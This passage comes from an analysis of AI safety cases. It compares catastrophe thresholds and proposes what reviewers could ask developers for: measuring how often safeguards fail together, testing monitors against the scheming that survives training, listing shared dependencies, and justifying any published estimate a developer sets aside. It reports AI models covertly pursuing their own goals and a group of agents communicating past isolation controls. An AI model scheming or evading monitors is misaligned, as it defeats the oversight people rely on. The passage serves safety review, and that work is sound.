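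Estimates also differ widely, partly because people measure different things. Clymer and colleagues count billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths as a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the financial threshold for severe harm at hundreds of billions of dollars. An accident that cost $20 billion and killed nobody would meet the first definition but fall well short of the second, so two developers could report very different risks for the same model.

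An AI developer can also correct a bad assumption much faster than a nuclear operator can raise a flood wall. Duke left its wall at Oconee below its own flood estimate for 18 years, whereas OpenAI changed its safeguards several times between July and November 2026. But evidence gathered on one model applies less well to the next, so a safety case can go out of date within months.

### What a reviewer could ask for now

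No one has settled who would review these safety cases. AISI offers its expertise but does not seek to impose requirements. The American proposal would place independent examiners inside companies, and Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body by early 2027. Any of these reviewers could make the following requests without waiting for a hazard curve.

A reviewer could ask the developer to measure how often safeguards fail together. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a training method reduced scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. If 1 percent remains after training and a monitor misses 5 percent of scheming in general, about 5 cases in 10,000 get past both safeguards, provided they fail independently. But the scheming that remains may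 also be the hardest to detect. If the monitor misses half of it, about 50 cases in 10,000 get through. The developer should therefore test the monitor on the behaviour that remains after training, because that is what it will face in use.

Such a test has to expose every safeguard to every attempt. If the network blocks an agent at the first step, the monitor never has to detect the later steps, so testers don't learn whether it would have. They can find out by simulating a breach of each barrier in turn. If none of 10,000 independent attempts defeats all the safeguards, testers can be 95 percent confident that the joint failure rate is no more than about 3 in 10,000, but only for attempts similar to those in the test.

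The safety case should also list what its safeguards share: the model family behind the monitors and graders, the network settings, the test contractor, and any reliance on a model's written reasoning. For each item, the developer could record which safeguards would fail if it failed, and who has checked this. The list would not need to include probabilities, and it would give people searching for defeaters a place to start.

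Finally, the developer should give a reason for each published estimate that it sets aside. It could state what the researchers measured, how their conditions differ from its own, how much weight it gives the estimate, and what change would lead it to reconsider, such as a new model or a larger group of agents. For instance, a developer that tests the isolation between its agents with ten at a time would have to explain why ten are enough when a group of 1,200 has already found a way to communicate.
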